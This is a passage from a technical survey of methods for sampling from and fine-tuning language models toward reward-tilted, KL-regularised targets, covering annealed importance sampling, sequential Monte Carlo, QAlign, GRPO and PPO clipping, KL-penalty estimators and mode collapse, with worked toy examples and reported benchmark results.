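The proof does not require the moves to mix well, that is, to carry a response quickly to all the places where π_s puts probability. The weights are correct even if a move does nothing, because such a move also leaves π_s unchanged. The proof does not need many levels either. *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* (2014) emphasises that the estimate of Z is unbiased for any number of levels and credits Neal with a different proof, which treats the whole path of a run as a single importance sample. Averages computed with self-normalised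 weights still have the bias described earlier.

#### What bad mixing costs

Poor moves increase variance. If the moves leave y at y₀, the factors multiply to exp(r(x, y₀)/β), and the run is ordinary importance sampling from the reference model.

Suppose the toy case has a single intermediate level at s = 0.5. The step from s = 0 to 0.5 has an effective fraction of 0.60, and the step from 0.5 to 1 has 0.40. The second step is harder, although both cover the same distance in s, because D has begun to dominate. If the move at s = 0.5 were perfect, giving a fresh draw from π_0.5 each time, the two factors of the weight would be independent and the whole run would have an effective fraction of 0.60 × 0.40, or about 0.24, compared with 0.056 for a single jump from s = 0 to 1.

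A realistic move does less, but the Metropolis–Hastings method ensures that it is valid. The method proposes a new response and accepts it with a suitable probability, otherwise keeping the old one. If the proposals are fresh draws from the reference model, the acceptance probability is min{1, exp(s · Δr/β)}, where Δr is the new reward minus the old.

| Moves at s = 0.5 | Effective fraction of the run |
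|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| 1 proposal | 0.062 |
| 10 proposals | 0.13 |
| 20 proposals | 0.19 |
| Perfect move | 0.24 |

A run that has reached D tends to stay there, since about 89% of proposals leave it unchanged. A run with ten proposals generates eleven responses and yields 0.13 effective samples, whereas eleven direct draws from the reference model yield 0.61. Annealing with this move therefore wastes compute. Annealing helps only if its moves can reach good responses with less compute than starting again from the prompt.

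In the toy case with perfect moves, four equal steps give an effective fraction of 0.53, and ten give 0.79. For K small steps the fraction is roughly exp(−g/K), where g is the average of r/β under the target minus its average under the reference model. For a 400-token response with a KL of 20 nats, a single jump needs about 485 million samples. If r/β is roughly normally distributed, g is 40, and 40 levels give an effective fraction of 0.37. The number of levels needed grows in proportion to g, while the number of samples needed for a single jump grows exponentially with the KL. These results depend on how well the moves mix, and *Hamiltonian Annealed Importance Sampling for partition function estimation* (2012) describes fast-mixing moves as the condition for practical use.

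Many implementations also resample between levels, copying responses with large weights, dropping those with small ones and resetting the weights to be equal. In the toy case with perfect moves, this leaves only the last step's fraction of 0.40 at the end. Resampling cannot introduce a response that no run has found, so it too relies on the moves. Neal considered annealed importance sampling most attractive for distributions with isolated modes (separate regions of high probability) or when the normalising constant itself is wanted.

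### Moves for text

An autoregressive model, which writes from left to right, cannot sample directly from π_s, just as it cannot from π*, because a reward for the whole response breaks the token-by-token structure. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) gives a similar warning about other models built from a chain of conditional probabilities. Changing single words is also difficult, because a new word in the middle of a sentence may make everything after it improbable.

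Faria and colleagues found a more natural move in 2024 for machine translation, in a method they named Quest. It cuts the current response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, applied it to reward-weighted targets under the name QAlign:

1. Pick a position in the current response y uniformly at random and delete everything from there on.
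2. Let the reference model complete the text, giving y′.
3. Accept y′ with probability min{1, exp((r(x, y′) − r(x, y))/β) · |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length in tokens. Otherwise keep y.

The formula contains no model probabilities, so the method works through a commercial interface that only returns text. The probability of the text before the cut cancels because both responses share that text. The reference probability of the new ending also cancels, because it raises the target probability of y′ and the chance of proposing it by the same factor. The length ratio remains because a long response has more places to cut, which makes any particular cut less likely. At β = 1, a candidate of equal length whose reward is one point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one with the same reward but twice the length has a 50% chance. Using the move at level s of a ladder requires multiplying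 the reward difference by s.

QAlign runs one chain at s = 1 for each prompt, without a ladder of intermediate distributions, and chooses a final answer by a vote among the samples. With Llama 3.1 8B and a reward model trained for the task, QAlign raised accuracy relative to a single response by 35% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 98% on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. With a general reward model and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, it raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 57% relative to a single response. QAlign also beat a version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO, even when the DPO model used the same compute for majority voting.

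Part of these gains comes from voting, so the comparison with weighted majority voting is more informative. That method gives each answer from the reference model a vote of exp(r/β), which is importance sampling toward the same target followed by the same kind of vote. QAlign did better, so its moves were evidently worth the extra computation on these tasks. However, accuracy after a vote is only a loose measure of whether the samples follow π*.

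Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the same move, which physicists call transition path sampling, at several levels of tilt. They study TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, and look for completions that are unusually hard to read or have extreme probabilities. They run separate chains at each level and pool the results, rather than carrying a weighted sample from one level to the next. The weight of each pooled sample depends on the normalising constants of all the levels, which they find by solving a system of equations, one per level. They aim to estimate how often the original model would produce such text, but the pooled samples could also be used to train a model toward the distribution at any level.

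#### Openings that stop changing

Faria and Smith acknowledge that successive samples in cut-and-regenerate share all the text before the cut, which slows exploration. The problem grows with response length. For a 400-token response, the first token can change only if the cut falls at the start, which happens once in 400 proposals, and the whole new response must then be good enough to be accepted.

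Suppose a response has 20 sentences of equal length, each with a 10% chance of containing some desired feature, and each occurrence multiplies the response's weight by 9. Responses from the target distribution then have the feature in half their sentences on average. Direct importance sampling yields about one effective sample per 750 million draws. The chain accepts 60% of proposals that replace only the last sentence. But a cut at the start typically replaces a response that has ten occurrences with one that has two, and the chance of acceptance is then 9⁻⁸, or about one in 43 million. The opening can still change when s is low, but it almost never changes once s is near 1, so the run depends on openings chosen when the reward had little influence.

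### Sequential Monte Carlo along the tokens

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids this problem by scoring partial responses as it generates them. It grows many responses in parallel and, after each token, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Its stages are lengths of text instead of values of s.

To judge an unfinished response, the method needs a prediction of its reward. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to make it. The prediction ψ_t(y_{1:t}), called a twist function, scores the first t tokens, and its ideal value is

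ψ*_t(y_{1:t}) = E_ref[ exp(r(x, y)/β) | y_{1:t} ]

This is the average of the exponential weight over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. A simple version of the algorithm, starting from N empty responses, repeats three steps:

1. Extend each response by one token drawn from the reference model.
2. Give it the weight ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}, the ratio of its new prediction to its previous one. At the last token, use the actual exp(r/β) in place of ψ_t.
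3. Unless the responses are complete, draw N of them with replacement in proportion to their weights.

In the toy case, suppose that A and B begin with one word and C and D with another. Of 1,000 sampled first words, about 100 lead to C or D. The ideal predictions at β = 1 are 21.5 for those and 1.57 for the others, so after resampling about 603 of the 1,000 responses begin with the second word, which matches the target's share. Around 60 of them become D, compared with 10 under direct sampling. The final effective fraction is 0.29 for large N.

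A more efficient version uses the prediction to choose each token, drawing it from π_ref · ψ_t normalised over the vocabulary. This samples exactly from the target if the predictions are perfect, and even if they aren't, the final reward and the weights keep the estimate of Z unbiased, for much the same reason as in annealed importance sampling. Zhao and colleagues use these estimates to bound log Z when they evaluate other methods. They report that twisted sampling worked for drawing undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling in missing text.

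Learning ψ takes training data and compute before any sampling starts. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, avoid this by writing several continuations of a prefix and averaging their scores. Since this takes a lot of computation, they first select blocks of text using a score for the text so far. They use continuations only for duplicates with low rewards, which they try to improve by cut-and-regenerate. With Qwen2.5-7B they report 87.8% on HumanEval (programming problems) and 78.4% on MATH500 (competition mathematics problems), better than the same model trained with GRPO. The selection and improvement stages aim at slightly different distributions, so the full procedure does not guarantee correct samples. The results are evidence about answer quality, and the method uses far more computation per answer than a trained model needs.

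#### How errors in the predictions compound

Token-by-token guidance is attractive because it only has to correct for the gap between the target and the reference model at one token at a time. If the target makes each token at most twice as likely as the reference model does, it can still make a response of H tokens 2^H times as likely. Rejection sampling on whole responses would then need about 2^H samples for each one it accepts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens to this advantage when the predictor, called a process verifier or value function in the paper, is slightly wrong.

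Their first example has three tokens, a, b and c, which the reference model picks with equal probability. A response is acceptable if it contains no c, so the target picks a and b equally often. The predictor overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. A sampler that chooses each token by π_ref times the prediction, without weights or resampling, therefore picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at each step. We can measure its error by the total variation distance from the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For responses of H tokens, this distance grows as ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. When ε is 10%, it is 0.02 for one token, and about 0.37 for 400 tokens and 0.87 for 4,000.

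Weighting the finished responses removes the bias, but the effective fraction of samples still shrinks as responses get longer. In this example it would be 0.40 at 400 tokens and about 0.0001 at 4,000. Resampling after every token does better because a response that has just gained from an overrated *a* gets a lower weight at the next token. This correction works because the error lasts for only one token. If the predictor overrates a whole line of argument until its last sentence, sequential Monte Carlo is left with copies of the wrong openings.

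In the second example, the prediction is correct but comes one token late. It therefore gives no guidance about the current token, and the sampler reproduces the reference model. The KL divergence from the target is at least 0.1 nats per token, even though the prediction is never off by more than a factor of two.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy, VGB, that lets the sampler delete tokens. The algorithm walks at random over partial responses. It can add a token, with probability proportional to π_ref times the prediction for the longer text, or remove the last one, with probability proportional to the prediction for the current text. For technical reasons it also stays put half of the time. If the exact reward is available for complete responses and the predictions are wrong by at most a bounded factor, the distribution of completed responses converges to the target. But the proven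 bound on running time grows with the cube of the length. A refinement reduces this to the square, which for 1,000 tokens means on the order of a million steps.

The experiments are small. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, and the authors compared the lengths of acceptable outputs with those expected from the target distribution. The error was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for ordinary guided sampling. The two methods gave almost the same fraction of distinct outputs. VGB stopped as soon as it reached a complete response, a shortcut that the theory does not cover.

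The paper also shows that errors do not compound if the predictor is consistent, meaning that its values are exactly right for some other reward. A network fitted to scores by regression is usually not consistent. A fine-tuned language model is automatically consistent if one uses the ratio π_θ/π_ref for a prefix as the prediction, because that ratio is always the average of the ratios for the possible complete responses. Consistency does not remove error in the overall fit, and such a model may be harder to train than a separate predictor.

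### Training up the ladder

Every sampler so far starts afresh on each prompt. Training can preserve the progress made at one level, because a model that has learned π_s is a good source of samples for the next. For an autoregressive model the procedure would be:

1. Start with π_θ equal to the reference model and s = 0.
2. Choose a slightly higher level s′ and draw responses from π_θ.
3. Weight each by π_ref · exp(s′ · r/β)/π_θ. Optionally, resample and apply some moves at level s′.
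4. Fit π_θ to the weighted responses by maximum likelihood.
5. Repeat from step 2 until s′ = 1.

The trained model's samples are unweighted, so the weights no longer multiply from level to level. In the toy case with a level at s = 0.5 and a perfect fit, the two rounds have effective fractions of 0.60 and 0.40 instead of an overall fraction of 0.24.

If π_θ matches π_s exactly, the weight in step 3 reduces to exp((s′ − s) · r/β), apart from a constant. Using this short weight takes less compute but relies on the previous round having reached its target. Suppose that after the first round the model gives D a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.083. The short weight then carries this error into the final result, giving D a probability of 0.29. With the full weight, the target for D is still 0.416.

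Midgley and colleagues published a precursor of this scheme, flow annealed importance sampling bootstrap, in 2023. It trains a normalising flow, a network that can generate samples and compute their exact density. Annealed importance sampling improves the flow's samples, and the flow then learns from the improved versions. The method was designed for continuous quantities such as the positions of atoms.

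#### Corrected self-training

*Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training* (Nguyen, Dau and Thiéry, 2026) trains a single network for all levels, with the level as an input. At each chosen level, the algorithm draws samples from the network, corrects them with importance weights, and then applies resampling and Markov-chain moves. It reweights the resulting samples to the next level and stores them in that level's training buffer. The network trains on all the buffers at once, so it can reuse samples that took a lot of computation to produce and continues to train on the easier levels.

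The tests cover mixtures of Gaussian distributions, two systems of interacting particles and a small molecule, but no language models. The results can depend heavily on correcting the finished model's output. On a 50-dimensional mixture with 2⁵⁰ modes, correction reduced one measure of error from 4.3 to 0.32. On a system of 13 particles, the uncorrected samples had nearly the right shapes, but the error in their energies exceeded 10,000. Physicists can apply the correction whenever they use the model, but people who use a fine-tuned language model normally get its raw samples, so the model has to fit the target well without correction.

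#### Discrete Tilt Matching

*Discrete Tilt Matching* applies the ladder to masked diffusion language models, which start from a blank response and fill in tokens in any order. The same response can arise through an enormous number of orders, so it is impractical to compute its total probability, and therefore the full weight in step 3. The method uses the short weight instead. In each phase, it samples responses from the current model, masks some of their tokens, and trains the model to fill them in, weighting the loss by exp(h · r), where h is the increase in tilt.

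To reduce noise, much as a baseline does in policy gradients, the loss replaces part of each observed token with the current model's prediction. When h is small, the weight is close to 1, so the training signal is mostly that prediction plus a small correction that depends on the reward. On a maze task, the model kept a variety of good paths when trained with this replacement and a step of 2.5. Without the replacement, or with a step of 7.5, it collapsed to a few nearly identical paths.

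On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a given total, the paper compared step sizes of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 with equal compute, and 6 worked best. It attributes the weaker results of small steps to errors that accumulate when phases end before the model has fitted its target. Larger steps put each new target too far away. More intermediate targets are therefore not always better when a model has to learn each one.

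The main experiments fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The figures below are percentage accuracies for responses of up to 256 tokens. SPG, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion language models, was the strongest competitor on all four tasks.

| Task | Before training | SPG | Discrete Tilt Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 27.7 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| Countdown | 16.8 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
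| GSM8K | 77.2 | 86.1 | 81.6 |

Discrete Tilt Matching wins on the two puzzles and loses on the two mathematics sets. The paper suggests this may be because better local predictions translate less directly into long chains of reasoning. There is also slight evidence that the method preserves rare behaviour, as it should in theory. On Countdown problems that need multiplication or division, the original model scored 1.95%, the model trained with Discrete Tilt Matching 2.78% and the SPG model 0%, though these differences are tiny.

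#### RePULSe

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, which trains autoregressive language models but does not raise s in steps. It uses simple importance weights instead of annealed runs. It also tilts toward low reward instead of high reward. Its target is the current model multiplied by exp(−r/β), which concentrates on bad responses that the model might still produce. This target changes as the model improves.

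A second language model learns to imitate the moving target, and importance weights correct its samples. The main model trains on an ordinary reinforcement learning loss on its own responses, plus a loss that lowers the probability of the bad responses the second model has found. The second model learns by a forward-KL method to cover as many kinds of failure as possible.

A test with DistilGPT2 used outputs of two tokens, which made it possible to calculate the total probability of offensive words almost exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly but then made little further progress, because the model rarely produced the words any more. RePULSe kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward. Larger tests used SmolLM-135M with up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B with up to 100. For a given average return, RePULSe produced bad outputs less often than the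 alternatives, including a version that drew its bad examples from the main model itself. The comparison with that version is the best evidence here that a learned source of samples helps in language-model training.

All methods in these comparisons used the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. This made little difference because training was close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, standard methods given twice the training did much better than RePULSe. In the two larger tests, outputs counted as bad if the reward model used in training scored them below a threshold, so the results depend on how well its scores identify bad outputs.

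## Reverse-KL training on the model's own samples

Reverse KL is an average over the model being trained, so its samples come from ordinary text generation. The methods described so far use forward KL, which averages over the target, and they need weights, moves or predictions because they cannot sample from the target directly. The reverse-KL gradient is also the standard reinforcement learning update, so a developer who runs RLHF with a KL penalty is already training toward π*.

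### The gradient as a policy gradient

For one prompt, reverse KL is the sum over responses of π_θ · log(π_θ/π*). The parameters θ appear twice, in the weight and inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = Σ ∇π_θ · log(π_θ/π*) + Σ π_θ · ∇ log π_θ

Each term of the second sum equals ∇π_θ, and the probabilities always add up to one, so this sum is zero. In the first sum, replacing ∇π_θ with π_θ · ∇ log π_θ gives an average over the model's own samples:

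∇KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = E_π_θ[ log(π_θ/π*) · ∇ log π_θ ]

By the definition of the target, log(π_θ/π*) equals log(π_θ/π_ref) − r/β + log Z. The last term is the same for every response, so it multiplies the average of ∇ log π_θ, which is zero. What remains is

∇KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = −(1/β) · E_π_θ[ R(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

with R(y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

A policy gradient raises an average reward by following E[reward · ∇ log π_θ]. Descending the reverse KL is therefore a policy gradient with R as the reward, which agrees with the earlier identity between the penalised objective and reverse KL. Because R depends on θ, the gradient of its average would generally have a second term. Korbak and colleagues show that here this term is −β times the average of ∇ log π_θ, which is zero, so the trainer can treat R as a fixed number.

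The adjusted reward R penalizes each response for how much more likely it has become since training began. When the model matches the target distribution, R equals β log Z for every response, which is 1.27 in the toy case at β = 1. Until then, training tends to raise the probability of responses whose R is above the model's average and lower the probability of those below it.

### One training step

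The basic algorithm repeats four steps for each prompt:

1. Draw several responses from the current model.
2. Score each one and compute R from its reward and its log-probabilities under the current and reference models.
3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average R of the other responses in the group. The result is the advantage.
4. Move θ along the average of advantage × ∇ log π_θ, then discard the samples.

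Suppose the model is at the halfway state used earlier, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20 for A to D, and it draws A, B, B and D. At β = 1, D's reward of 5 falls to an R of 2.00 because the model already produces D 20 times as often as the reference model does. A's R is 0.41, above its reward of 0, because the model produces A less often than the reference model does. B's R is 1.18. Each sample's advantage is its R minus the average R of the other three samples, which gives −1.05 for A, −0.02 for each B and 1.08 for D. The step therefore raises D's probability, lowers A's and barely changes B's.

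The logarithm keeps these numbers moderate. At the start of training, D's importance weight under forward KL is 148 times A's, while its adjusted reward is only 5 points higher. The drawback is that reverse KL makes slow progress on rare responses. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the start, the average reverse-KL step raises D's score by 0.045, compared with 0.406 for forward KL. Reverse KL can also initially move a score in the wrong direction. The target makes B less likely than the reference model does, and forward KL lowers B's score from the first step. Reverse KL raises it at first, because B's reward of 1 is above the current average of 0.53, and lowers it only once D has become common enough to raise the average.

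### PPO and GRPO

Zhang and Ba observe in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) that the dominant algorithms for language models are still this basic policy gradient and its variants. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO; Schulman et al., 2017) usually computes its baseline with a second network that predicts the reward from a partial response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO; Shao et al., 2024) omits this network and uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

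#### Clipping

Generating text is slow, so both algorithms take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated model, and the algorithm corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled. For each token it then maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. If A is positive, the token's gradient disappears once ρ passes 1.2. If A is negative, it disappears once ρ falls below 0.8.

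On the first step of a fresh batch, ρ = 1 everywhere, so clipping does nothing and the gradient is exact. Later steps leave out some of the samples whose ρ has moved furthest from 1, and these steps no longer follow the objective's gradient. If R includes the penalty, every advantage is zero at the target, so clipping mainly affects how training reaches the target and how fast. It slows absolute changes in probability most for rare responses. If D were a single token and its ρ never moved past the clipping band, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.416 would take at least 21 batches.

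#### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. *DuraS2ST* (2026), which adapts the method to speech translation, gives the formula for each reward component as

A_i = (r_i − μ)/(σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ changes the target, unlike clipping. GRPO adds the KL penalty separately, so the division has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by σ, which differs between prompts and changes during training. For a yes/no reward and a success rate of 1%, σ is about 0.1, so the division multiplies the reward by about ten. In the toy case where C and D are acceptable, rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1, the exact target gives acceptable responses 23% of the probability. With large groups,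 division by σ and an otherwise correct penalty, training settles at about 45%. If the trainer instead includes the penalty in the reward R before normalising it, both parts are divided by the same number, and the target for a single prompt does not change.

Normalisation also removes the scale of the reward. A group whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point gets advantages as large as those of a group whose scores differ by ten points, even if the small differences are noise in the reward model.

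### Estimating the KL penalty

The penalty is an average over all possible responses, so trainers estimate it from samples. The table below gives formulas for three common estimates, K1, K2 and K3, where u is log(π_θ/π_ref) for a sampled response. The last two columns describe the average gradient for a single choice from a list of responses.

| Estimate | Formula | Average equals the KL? | Inside the reward | Differentiated as a loss |
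|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | u | Yes | Correct | Zero |
| K2 | u²/2 | No | Wrong | Correct |
| K3 | exp(−u) − 1 + u | Yes | Wrong | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) |

The KL estimate can be included in the reward, where it is a fixed number that multiplies ∇ log π_θ, or used as a loss, which software differentiates. Changing θ affects the KL by changing both the value of u for each response and which responses the model samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that differentiating an estimate as a loss captures only the change in u, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed.

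For K1, the first effect is ∇ log π_θ, which averages zero, so minimising K1 as a loss adds noise but no penalty. K3 adds the term exp(−u) − 1, which also averages zero, to make the estimate less noisy. Tang and Munos multiply this term by a factor λ. The estimate still averages to the KL for any λ, but the average gradient of the loss is λ times the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). The entire penalty therefore comes from a term that could be doubled or deleted without changing the average estimate. GRPO's standard implementation minimises K3 as a loss in this way.

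The divergence that K3 minimises has its arguments the other way round from the intended penalty. (Tang and Munos call it "reverse KL"; most other papers call it forward.) Both penalties are smallest when the model equals the reference model, but combined with a reward they lead to different places. With KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimum is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r(x, y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case at β = 1, this gives D a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.42. At β = 0.5 the difference goes the other way, with 0.89 instead of 0.97. A trainer therefore can't correct for the wrong penalty by choosing a slightly different β once and for all.

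The per-sample gradients explain the difference. For a response with log-ratio u, the correct factor is u, while K3's is 1 − exp(−u). If the model produces a response 20 times as often as the reference model does, the correct factor is 3.0 and K3's is 0.95. At 1,000 times as often, the correct factor is 6.9 and K3's is still below 1. K3 used as a loss therefore hardly strengthens its correction as a response gains probability, but it corrects too strongly when a response loses probability. For a response that has become 20 times rarer, the correct factor is −3.0 and K3's is −19.

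Placing K3 inside the reward does more harm. The same response, now 20 times too rare, has a K3 value of 16, and subtracting this from its reward makes the model produce it even less. For a single choice, the average gradient equals the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) minus KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). Training can lower this difference without limit by pushing the probability of some responses toward zero.

#### What happens over many tokens

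The correct gradient weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones, because an early word may be ordinary in itself but lead to text that the reference model would almost never write. Token-level losses, which add up a separate KL loss at each position, omit this influence, so even an accurate estimate at every position gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. Tang and Munos note that with K3, the summed loss does not give even a partial gradient of any established divergence between the two models' full responses.

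One simple repair is to put K1 in the reward, which gives the whole gradient. Another is to add an estimate to both the reward and the loss, which gives the whole gradient up to a constant factor. Zhang and Ba instead multiply the token-level estimate by π_θ divided by a frozen copy of itself. This ratio always equals 1, so it leaves the estimate's value unchanged, but its derivative adds the missing gradient term for how the parameters affect sampling at that position.

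#### Experiments with language models

The error matters less when the model stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, once with K3 as a loss and once with the correct token-level gradient. The two runs gained about the same reward for a given KL, probably because the two divergences are nearly equal when the models are close. K1 as a loss gained the least reward for its KL at every β, as expected, because it applies no penalty. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL alone. These two models started far apart, and K3 as a loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, and whole-response gradients reduced it faster.

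Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3, each as a loss and in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the MATH dataset, always using fresh samples. K1 as a loss was unstable in several runs. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. They attribute the collapse to high bias and variance, but the subtracted divergence described above may be a more specific cause. Training was stable with K3 as a loss and with K1 in the reward.

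Of the two stable methods, K1 in the reward scored higher on all the evaluation tasks. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university physics, chemistry and biology, while Llama's was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Because the larger gain was in a different area for each model, these figures don't support a general claim that the correct gradient helps most outside the training subject. Accuracy fell as the penalty coefficient β rose, even when the estimate was right.

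Shah and colleagues also tested training on outdated samples, where none of the four combinations gives an exact gradient. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss again stabilised training, while using K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward did not.

For long reasoning with reliable rewards, Zhang and Ba instead recommend a token-level penalty in the loss. They accept that the whole-response gradient is correct for the stated objective, but argue that it penalizes each token for divergence thousands of tokens later, which they find does not help. Combined with GRPO, their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. It also replaces the fixed reference model with a moving average of the model's recent weights, so the gain can't be attributed to the token-level penalty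 alone. With a moving reference, there is no fixed π* to approach, and the penalty limits how fast the model changes but no longer limits how far it can move from its starting point.

### Mode-dropping

Even with a correct gradient, the model learns only from the responses it produces. The toy case at β = 1 shows how reverse KL treats responses the model never produces. The second model in the table never produces D and keeps A, B and C in the target's proportions.

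| Model | Reverse KL to the target | Forward KL to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, untrained | 0.741 | 1.41 |
| Never D | 0.538 | Infinite |
| Always D | 0.876 | Infinite |

The model that never produces D, the target's most likely response, still has a lower reverse KL to the target than the untrained model does. If a model omits responses with a total target probability of m and keeps the target's relative probabilities for the rest, its reverse KL is only −log(1 − m). This is 0.538 nats for omitting D, which has a target probability of 0.416, and 0.01 nats for omitting a group of rare responses with a total probability of 1%.

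This model's samples can't show that D is missing. A, B and C all have an adjusted reward of 0.733, so every advantage is zero after subtracting the baseline. The advantages would also be zero at a perfect fit, where the shared adjusted reward would be β log Z. That value is higher than 0.733, but it isn't known during training. An actual network never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. If it produces D once in a million responses, D's adjusted reward is 14.2, and one sample of D would cause a large correction. The average gradient therefore still points toward the target, but it takes about a million draws to sample D and get that correction.

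*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the matching result for forward KL. If a set of responses has a share a under the target and b under the model, forward KL is at least

a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

which goes to infinity as b goes to zero. With the other responses in the right proportions, lowering D's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises forward KL from 1.24 to 3.16. Reverse KL stays between 0.48 and 0.54. The growth is only logarithmic, though, and a sampled forward-KL loss is just as ignorant of D if no batch contains it.

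Unlike forward KL, reverse KL rises sharply when a model gives probability to responses its target would almost never write, which makes it useful when the model must avoid such responses. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) demonstrates this by comparing a bell-shaped target with a slightly shifted copy. Moving 5% of the copy's probability to an invented peak six standard deviations away raised forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. As the invented peak moves further away, reverse KL grows with the square of the distance, while forward KL stays nearly flat.

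The table also counts against a simple version of the claim that reverse KL seeks a single mode. "Always D" is the best of the models that always give the same response, but it scores worse than the untrained model.

### Does reverse KL cause the loss of diversity?

Models' outputs often become less varied during reinforcement learning. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics with known answers, accuracy on a single attempt rises while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, often falls. It lists the mode-seeking reverse KL among the causes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says that GRPO reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and stops exploring others. To counter this, it approximates forward KL over each group of sampled responses.

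The direct claim has a problem, because GRPO with K3 as a loss does not minimise reverse KL to π*. A run with no penalty has no such target either, because its optimum is to produce only the highest-scoring responses. These runs can lose diversity, but not by minimising reverse KL to π*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, offer another explanation. In the textbook example, reverse KL settles on one mode because the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible distribution recovers both peaks when either forward or reverse KL is fully minimised, which they confirm in small simulations. Because a language model is flexible, they look for the cause of the narrowness in the target distribution.

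The argument uses the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, given earlier. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the target makes the better answer e^100 times as likely as the other, a factor above 10⁴³, so a model that fit the target exactly would almost always give the better answer. If the rewards are equal, the answers' relative probabilities are the same as under the reference model at every β, so an unusual correct solution never becomes more likely relative to a common one. If one answer has a higher reward and the other a higher reference probability, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted this crossover at β = 0.132, and the trained model's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. In the toy case, A and D are equally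 likely at β = 1.22.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every response a non-zero probability. The probabilities are non-zero, but a response with a probability below 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never be sampled.

#### The evidence from equal rewards

The argument about unequal rewards is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. Equal rewards are a better test because the target then keeps all correct answers in their original proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which had been more likely before training.

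They attribute this to the target, but the target explains only part of it. If the original model chose 1 in 90% of its valid answers, the exact target would too. Complete collapse goes further than the target, unless the original odds were already extreme, and a run that settled on 2 moved against those odds. Tan and Hong show that on an idealised training path with a yes/no reward, the distance to the target depends only on the model's current and target accuracy. Correct answers keep their relative odds along that path, but actual training samples a few responses at a time, so chance shifts these odds. At β = 0.001, the pull back toward the original odds is weak. If two answers should be equally likely and the model gives one of them 90% of the time, their adjusted rewards differ by 0.002, compared with a difference of 1 between right and wrong answers.

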